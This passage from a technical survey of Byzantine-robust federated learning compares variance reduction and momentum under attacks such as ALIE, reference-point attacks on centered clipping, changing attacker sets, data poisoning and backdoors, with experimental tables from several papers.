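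Computing the best coefficient in every round would take as much work as computing full gradients, so their method, α-SVRG, uses a preset value that decreases linearly to zero during training. They tested it on ImageNet with AdamW, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. For the two largest models, with 86 and 89 million parameters, ordinary SVRG lowered validation accuracy from 81.6% to 78.0% and from 83.7% to 80.8%, while α-SVRG gave 81.6% and 83.1%. For the four smaller models, α-SVRG changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.5 percentage points. It reduced the training loss of all six models, but only slightly.

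These experiments included no Byzantine clients, and the decreasing coefficient would be poorly suited to defending against them. As the coefficient approaches zero, honest clients go back to sending plain stochastic gradients. This happens at the end of training, when the true gradient is usually small and noise helps an attacker most. A small coefficient prevents SVRG from harming a deep network but leaves most of the noise in place.

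### Byz-VR-MARINA on a medical dataset

In *Bant* (2026), Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues write that variance-reduced Byzantine methods converge only moderately well in deep learning and tend to overfit. They also object that Gorbunov and colleagues tested Byz-VR-MARINA without measuring test accuracy. This objection is fair, because the logistic regression experiments described earlier measured only training loss. For the overfitting claim, Molodtsov and colleagues cite Defazio and Bottou, who found higher variance and slightly slower progress but did not report overfitting.

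Their own method, Bant, weights each client by how much its gradient reduces the loss on a small trusted dataset held by the server, so it can work even when most clients are Byzantine. They compared it with other defences, including Byz-VR-MARINA, on heart recordings from five hospitals, each acting as one client. They trained an 18-layer network to detect atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. They measured performance by the G-mean, which multiplies the share of ill patients correctly identified by the share of healthy patients correctly identified and takes the square root.

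Without attackers, Byz-VR-MARINA had a G-mean of 0.010, while every other method reached at least 0.92. A value this low means that the network misdiagnosed nearly all patients or nearly all healthy people. When 40% of clients were Byzantine and used ALIE, Byz-VR-MARINA reached 0.012, compared with 0.876 for centered clipping with nearest neighbour mixing and 0.947 for Bant.

Byz-VR-MARINA failed before any attack, so the problem lay in optimisation, not robustness. An unsuitable step size could also cause such a failure. The method can train a deep network, since it reached 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without attackers in experiments by Li and colleagues, but momentum-based methods reached 80% or more in the same test.

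### Worker momentum on CIFAR-10

The case for reducing noise in deep networks is stronger for worker momentum, which does not rely on old and new gradients of the same sample being similar. Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and batches of 32. Five clients were Byzantine under the ALIE, bit-flipping and label-flipping attacks, and 11 were under inner-product manipulation (IPM), to make that attack stronger.

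They plotted accuracy over 100 passes through the data for the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean, Krum and centered clipping. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate for all five rules, particularly under ALIE and IPM, and more momentum made it more stable. Centered clipping was best in almost every case, and under ALIE and IPM it came very close to the accuracy of ordinary averaging without attackers.

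These results hold with more attackers than the proven guarantee for centered clipping allows. They also fit the explanation that momentum leaves attackers less noise to hide in, because the benefit was largest against the two attacks that hide in the noise of honest clients' updates. But momentum often improves training without attackers too, so comparing results only under attack cannot show how much of the gain comes from robustness.

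### Momentum and variance reduction in the same setup

In 2026, Li and colleagues compared single momentum, double momentum and variance reduction on two image datasets. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and a network with two convolutional layers on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. Eight of the 20 clients were Byzantine. Batches contained 64 images for CIFAR-10 and 32 for FEMNIST, and the momentum methods used η = 0.1.

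Single momentum means Byz-EF21-SGDM and double momentum means Byz-DM21. Byz-VR-DM21 adds the variance-reducing correction to double momentum. As in the logistic regression tests, these three methods use top-k compression and Byz-VR-MARINA uses random sparsification, each sending 10% of the entries. The table shows test accuracy in percent with nearest neighbour mixing and the geometric median. Each value is the highest accuracy reached within 5,000 rounds, averaged over three runs.

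| Data and method | No attack | ALIE | IPM | Label-flipping | Sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, similar data at each client** | | | | | |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 71.1 | 50.8 | 42.9 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| Single momentum | 80.9 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| Double momentum | 80.1 | 63.5 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 78.4 |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | 82.3 | 68.6 | 66.2 | 73.3 | 81.2 |
| **CIFAR-10, very different data** | | | | | |
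| Byz-VR-MARINA | 64.2 | 42.8 | 26.8 | 51.7 | 63.1 |
| Single momentum | 72.6 | 20.2 | 27.4 | 66.1 | 65.3 |
| Double momentum | 75.8 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 57.1 | 68.1 |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | 79.0 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 70.5 |
| **FEMNIST, similar data at each client** | | | | | |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 70.7 | 61.2 | 51.5 | 68.9 | 62.8 |
| Single momentum | 80.3 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 80.2 |
| Double momentum | 81.9 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.5 |
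| Byz-VR-DM21 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 |

Byz-VR-DM21 was best in most columns, though often only slightly ahead of the next best method. Byz-VR-MARINA did worst in most of them, and its result under ALIE on similar CIFAR-10 data is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 25 points.

Random sparsification alone probably does not explain Byz-VR-MARINA's weakness. In an additional CIFAR-10 test, Li and colleagues included Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which uses the same sparsification and also computes occasional full gradients. Its accuracy was close to that of Byz-VR-DM21 and in some cases slightly above that of double momentum. One important difference is that Byz-DASHA-PAGE does not use Byz-VR-MARINA's shared aggregate.

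The result also qualifies Defazio and Bottou's objection. At least two methods with variance-reducing corrections can train ResNet-20 about as well as momentum, or slightly better. Both compare the gradient at the current model with the gradient at the previous one, rather than at a reference model that is up to a full pass over the data old.

### Less room for attackers or better optimisation?

A technique can raise accuracy under attack by limiting the harm attackers can do or by improving training in general. A general improvement should also appear without attackers, so the no-attack column helps separate the two explanations. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Li and colleagues added a second average to single momentum, and when they added the variance-reducing correction to double momentum.

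| Change | Data | No attack | ALIE | IPM | Label-flipping | Sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second average | CIFAR-10, similar | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −6.8 | −1.7 |
| Second average | CIFAR-10, different | +3.2 | +35.6 | +28.2 | −8.9 | +2.9 |
| Second average | FEMNIST | +1.5 | +6.5 | +3.6 | +4.3 | +1.3 |
| Correction | CIFAR-10, similar | +2.2 | +5.2 | +1.9 | +7.4 | +2.8 |
| Correction | CIFAR-10, different | +3.2 | +3.6 | +5.7 | +7.0 | +2.4 |
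| Correction | FEMNIST | +0.2 | −0.1 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

On CIFAR-10, much of the correction's benefit looks like better optimisation, because the correction also raised accuracy by two to three points without attackers. With the geometric median and similar data across clients, it raised accuracy by 2.9 points more under ALIE than without an attack. This would be expected if reducing noise limits the harm attackers can do, but the standard error of that difference is about three points if the runs were independent. The difference was 2.0 points with the coordinate-wise median and 1.1 points with the trimmed mean.

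When clients held very different data, this advantage mostly disappeared. For the geometric median, the correction's gain was only 0.4 points larger under ALIE than without attackers. For the coordinate-wise median, the correction added 3.0 points without attackers and 0.2 under ALIE. For the trimmed mean, it added 6.9 points without attackers but subtracted 2.0 under ALIE. These results fit the theory for clients with different data.

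The correction helped most against label-flipping, an attack that does not rely on hiding in noise. Under this attack, the second average had lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7 to 9 points, and the correction restored it to roughly the level of single momentum, possibly because it removes the lag that the first average introduces. If so, the correction also improves optimisation.

When clients held different CIFAR-10 data, the second average had a much larger effect than the correction. It added 36 points under ALIE but only 3 without attackers, so better optimisation alone cannot explain the gain. Lower sampling noise does not fully explain it either. At the same η, double momentum also has twice the lag of single momentum, which accounts for nearly all of its noise reduction. Comparing the two at equal lag would show whether the second average itself matters.

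Li and colleagues' implementation of ALIE may also matter. Attackers computed the mean and standard deviation of honest clients' compressed changes, then sent a shifted mean. In the three momentum methods, the server adds each change to a stored vector for that client, so a shift repeated in every round builds up in the attackers' stored vectors. Unlike the original ALIE, the attack is then no longer hidden within the noise of a single round. Double momentum makes honest messages change more smoothly, which may shrink the shift that attackers add each round.

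The result for BR-DIANA, which uses no momentum, also suggests that the attack's strength varied between methods. When clients held very different data, BR-DIANA reached 60.5% accuracy under ALIE, slightly above Byz-VR-DM21 and three times the figure for single momentum. If sampling noise had determined the outcome, a method without momentum should have been among the most vulnerable.

The comparison between double momentum and Byz-VR-DM21 also leaves out the extra gradients the correction requires. With the same computation, double momentum could have used batches of 128 and halved the sampling noise entering its averages.

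The runs also stopped well short of the best accuracy for this type of network. Without attackers, the momentum methods reached 80% to 83% on CIFAR-10 with similar data, whereas Yang and colleagues reached 92% with their 20-layer classifier. A method that only trains faster has a larger advantage when training stops early. Attacks may widen that advantage by slowing progress, so a larger gain under attack is not conclusive evidence of robustness.

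The batch-size experiment by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, better distinguishes between the two explanations. With the geometric median, raising the batch size from 32 to 256 lowered accuracy by almost 3 points without attackers but raised it by more than 24 points when three of eight clients used ALIE. Better optimisation cannot explain this gain, because the larger batches made the model worse when nobody attacked. Lower sampling noise can therefore protect a deep network, at least against ALIE when clients hold similar data. There is much weaker evidence that SVRG-type corrections provide this protection more efficiently than larger batches or momentum.

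## Can attackers adapt to lower noise?

ALIE weakens when honest clients send less noisy messages, because its shift is a fixed multiple of those messages' standard deviation. But an attacker who knows about the defence can choose a different attack. Differences between clients' data still make malicious messages harder to detect, and some attacks exploit the memory that history-based defences rely on.

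### Attacks that scale with the honest spread

In the earlier one-parameter example, 20 attackers among 70 clients could shift the median by 0.52 standard deviations of the honest messages. Now suppose the honest clients' full gradients also differ, following a normal distribution with ζ = σ/2.

| Honest clients send | Standard deviation of honest messages | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
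| Plain stochastic gradients | 1.12σ | 0.58σ |
| Worker momentum with η = 0.1 | 0.55σ | 0.29σ |
| Full gradients | 0.50σ | 0.26σ |

Momentum halves the shift, but removing the rest of the noise lowers it by only another 9%. Attackers can repeat the remaining bias every round, and averaging over time does not distinguish them from honest clients with unusual data.

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura et al., 2022) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20. The table shows test accuracy in percent when 3 of 25 clients used ALIE.

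| Aggregator | Data | η = 1 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping | Similar | 29.4 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| Centered clipping | Different | 27.5 | 83.7 | 81.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Similar | 53.8 | 73.4 | 83.7 |
| Trimmed mean | Different | 47.5 | 43.9 | 63.5 |
| Geometric median | Similar | 50.7 | 60.0 | 84.1 |
| Geometric median | Different | 46.8 | 34.8 | 41.8 |

Strong momentum brought all three rules to about 84% accuracy or more when clients held similar data. When clients held different data, the geometric median stayed below 47% under ALIE but reached 84% under label-flipping, so ALIE caused most of the loss. The trimmed mean's lower accuracy is harder to interpret because it reached only 71% under label-flipping at η = 0.01. Centered clipping did well on both kinds of data here, but with seven attackers and η = 0.01 its accuracy was 80% on similar data and 31% on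 different data.

Momentum makes ALIE's shift smaller but also more consistent in direction. Özfatura and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between shifts in consecutive rounds (1 for identical directions) was 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 with η = 0.01. When they removed this consistency by reversing the shift's sign in every other round, training with the trimmed mean converged normally, although each malicious message was as far from the honest mean as before.

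### Attacks on the defence's reference point

The reference point in centered clipping is normally the previous round's aggregate. Clients that know the step size can work it out from the models the server broadcasts. Özfatura and colleagues showed that attackers can use this knowledge to avoid most of the clipping. The biased aggregate then becomes the reference point for the next round. Their attack does not use the standard deviation of honest clients' updates, so it does not automatically shrink when those clients reduce their noise.

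The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with similar data, 5 Byzantine clients among 25 and centered clipping with radius 1.

| Attack | η = 1 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 36.9 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| Attack on the reference point | 22.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| Label-flipping | 85.3 | 86.8 | 85.5 |

At η = 0.01, the new attack lowered accuracy by nearly 35 percentage points compared with training without attackers. The drop was about 40 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but only 7 on Fashion-MNIST. Momentum still helped, since accuracy doubled as η fell from 1 to 0.1. At η = 0.1, accuracy fell from 85% with one attacker among the 25 clients to 80% with two and 72% with three.

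The radius may explain part of the loss. Özfatura and colleagues kept it fixed when they changed η, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues multiply it by η for this form of momentum. At η = 0.01, the noise in honest messages has about 7% of its original standard deviation, so a fixed radius lets attackers deviate further relative to that noise. Reducing the radius from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy at this setting from 48.9% to 64.8%. But when clients held different CIFAR-10 data, training with momentum and the smaller radius failed even without attackers.

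The attack also reduced accuracy to 66% with the trimmed mean and 53% with the geometric median at η = 0.01, although neither rule uses a reference point. These results are consistent with the convergence theorems for worker momentum, which do not predict a network's accuracy after the 6,250 rounds of this experiment.

As a repair, Özfatura and colleagues propose sequential centered clipping, which makes the reference point hard to predict:

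1. The server sorts clients by the cosine similarity between their momentum and the reference, then divides them into clusters of similar clients.
2. It forms small groups by drawing one client at random from each cluster.
3. It averages the first group's messages, clips this average around the reference and uses the result as the reference for the next group.
4. It repeats this for the remaining groups, and the last result becomes the aggregate.

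An attacker does not know in advance which group it will join or which reference the server will use there. With η = 0.1, the method came close to the accuracy of attack-free training under all the attacks tested. It can still fail when attackers are spread across several clusters, because a group may then contain more than one attacker. This is partly why Özfatura and colleagues recommend momentum, which makes honest clients easier to group. They did not test an attack designed against the method.

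*Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (2024) also uses randomness, but it picks the whole aggregation rule at random from a set of robust rules. Its theorem assumes that fewer than half of the sampled clients are Byzantine in each round. It guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, so an error floor remains.

### When the Byzantine clients change

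With worker momentum, each client's message depends on its earlier gradients, so the convergence proofs assume that the same clients stay Byzantine throughout. If a client recovers from a fault, its running average still contains the faulty gradients. Their contribution takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth at η = 0.1, and 229 rounds at η = 0.01.

Attackers can gain an effective majority if the set of Byzantine clients changes over time. Suppose 20 of 70 clients are Byzantine at any time, and a different 20 take over after ten rounds. The server then receives contaminated averages from 40 clients, even though only 20 are Byzantine in any round. If the Byzantine set can change freely every round and each client provides one noisy gradient per round, the earlier lower bound of order δσ²/μ applies to every algorithm.

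*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) studies the cases between these extremes. It shows that worker momentum can fail even if the set of Byzantine clients changes in only about √T of the T rounds. A defence that uses no information from earlier rounds avoids this problem, but with ordinary batches the paper's analysis requires about T gradients per client in every round. The paper's method, DynaBRO, reduces the bias that attackers introduce within a round and needs far fewer gradients on average.

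It uses multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique that combines many cheap estimates with a few expensive ones. Let ĝ_j be the robust aggregate when every honest client averages 2^j fresh gradients at the current model. Each round has three steps:

1. The server draws a level J, which equals j with probability 2^(−j) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Honest clients send averages of 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J gradients.
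3. The server aggregates each of the three sets separately and updates the model with

$$g=\hat g_0+2^J(\hat g_J-\hat g_{J-1}).$$

If 2^J is greater than T, the server uses ĝ₀ alone. The factor 2^J cancels the probability of drawing that level. With R for the largest level allowed, the expected update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[g]=\mathbb{E}[\hat g_0]+\sum_{j=1}^{R}\mathbb{E}[\hat g_j-\hat g_{j-1}]=\mathbb{E}[\hat g_R].$$

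The intermediate levels cancel, which leaves the small bias of the largest batch. Each client computes at most 1 + 1.5 log₂ T gradients per round in expectation. For T = 10,000, the largest batch contains 8,192 gradients, but the average is about 21. The work is uneven, however, because about once in 8,192 rounds the server draws the largest batch and must wait for all its gradients.

Individual updates remain noisy, and their variance can be as high as 28σ²(κ + 1/n) log T if the aggregator has robustness coefficient κ. But this random error largely averages out over many rounds. When the Byzantine clients are fixed, the convergence bound matches the one for worker momentum up to a factor of √(log T).

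The cancellation requires ĝ_j to have the same expected value whether it serves as the larger or the smaller batch. Byzantine clients that know J could behave differently in the two cases, which would leave a bias. The server could prevent this by keeping J secret and collecting gradients one at a time until it has enough, but this would take more communication.

In DynaBRO, the set of Byzantine clients can change between rounds without doing harm, because each update uses only gradients from its own round. This does not contradict the lower bound for changing identities, which assumes that the set can change after every gradient, whereas DynaBRO assumes that it stays the same until a round's whole batch is complete.

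For changes during a round, Dorfman and colleagues add a filter. If ĝ_J and ĝ_{J−1} are farther apart than honest noise would plausibly explain, the server uses ĝ₀ alone. Let D be the number of rounds in which identities change during the computation, and suppose that no stochastic gradient is ever farther than V from the true gradient. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the average squared gradient is then at most of order

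$$V\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta(\kappa+1/n)}{T}}+V^2(\kappa+1/n)\,\frac{D}{T}.$$

The method can therefore tolerate D of order √T without converging more slowly. Beyond that, the error bound grows linearly with D. For T = 10,000, √T is 100, but the omitted constants are large. With 70 clients, a single such round adds more than 2V²(2κ + 1/n) to the bound.

In an MNIST experiment, 8 of 17 clients sent sign-flipped gradients, and a new random set of eight took over at regular intervals. The multilevel method's accuracy was stable regardless of how often the set changed. Worker momentum with η = 0.01 failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, while η = 0.1 still worked with changes every 20 rounds. Momentum averages each client's gradients over roughly the last 1/η rounds, which fits both results.

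The advantage was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where clients became Byzantine at random for 10 or 50 rounds. Momentum with η = 0.1 did slightly better when about a tenth of the clients were Byzantine on average. The multilevel method did much better when the average share was more than a third and some rounds had a Byzantine majority. Dorfman and colleagues compared methods at the same total number of gradients, but ran these experiments without the filter. Their theory assumes that clients hold identical data, and they say that applying the method directly when clients' data differ gives suboptimal bounds.

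Byz-VR-MARINA can also handle changes in which clients are honest from round to round, provided clients hold identical data. The earlier proof still applies in this case because honest clients build on a shared aggregate. However, the method computes full gradients, which require a finite dataset, and Dorfman and colleagues point out that the guarantees for such methods do not cover the loss on new data.

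Attackers can also choose when to take part. If Byzantine clients participate with probability p_B and honest clients with probability p_H, Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the expected Byzantine share among active clients as approximately

$$\frac{\delta p_B}{\delta p_B+(1-\delta)p_H}.$$

Suppose 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and always available, while each honest client is available in one round out of five. The average round then has 20 Byzantine and 16 honest clients. Lower noise does not restore the honest majority. Maric and Abbas recommend skipping rounds with too few clients and limiting the weight of clients that participate unusually often. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) instead aims to keep Byzantine clients from forming a majority in any aggregation round.

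### Poisoned data and backdoors

A client with poisoned training data may follow the protocol exactly. Variance reduction then helps it send a more accurate gradient of the loss on the poisoned data.

Suppose each clean sample has loss (x − a)²/2, where a has mean 0 and variance 1, and an attacker replaces 5% of every client's samples with ones where a = 3. Each client's full gradient becomes about x − 0.15 instead of x. The shift is about the same for every client, so no server-side aggregator can detect it, and training converges to about 0.15 instead of 0. Larger batches or SVRG only bring each client's message closer to the shifted gradient.

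Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, prove that the problem is unavoidable. If a share δ of the clients have completely poisoned data, and an attacker can also corrupt a share r of the samples at every other client, the best excess loss that any method can guarantee is of order

$$\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}+\frac{r\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

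for smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. The σ² in the second term measures how much a client's clean sample gradients differ from one another. That spread is a property of the data, so a less noisy estimate of their average does not reduce it. Plain averaging within a client may not even reach this order, because a single sample with a huge gradient can move the average arbitrarily far.

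When only whole clients are poisoned, r is zero and the floor has the same order as for Byzantine clients that send arbitrary vectors. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that worker momentum with the trimmed mean reaches this floor. Lower noise still speeds up training here, because the number of rounds needed includes a term proportional to σ².

A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave on particular inputs while its overall accuracy stays high. For example, a classifier might mislabel any image that contains a certain pattern. Noise reduction can limit how far such an attack moves the aggregate, but honest clients may have no samples with the pattern, so their gradients do little to correct the model's behaviour on it. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as separate from the attacks their momentum method addresses. The earlier experiments on variance reduction measured only loss or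 overall accuracy, neither of which would reveal a backdoor.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that Byzantine-robust aggregation could mitigate the backdoor attack but also discarded useful updates. Even without an attacker, median-based aggregation sharply reduced a word-prediction model's test accuracy, to 16.2%.

*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes two later, specialised defences. FLAME clusters client updates and reduces the weight of suspicious ones or discards them. FilterFL tries to identify and exclude the parts of an update that carry a backdoor. According to Özfatura and colleagues, FLAME offers some protection against attacks on overall accuracy, but it was not designed to stop time-coupled attacks such as ALIE.
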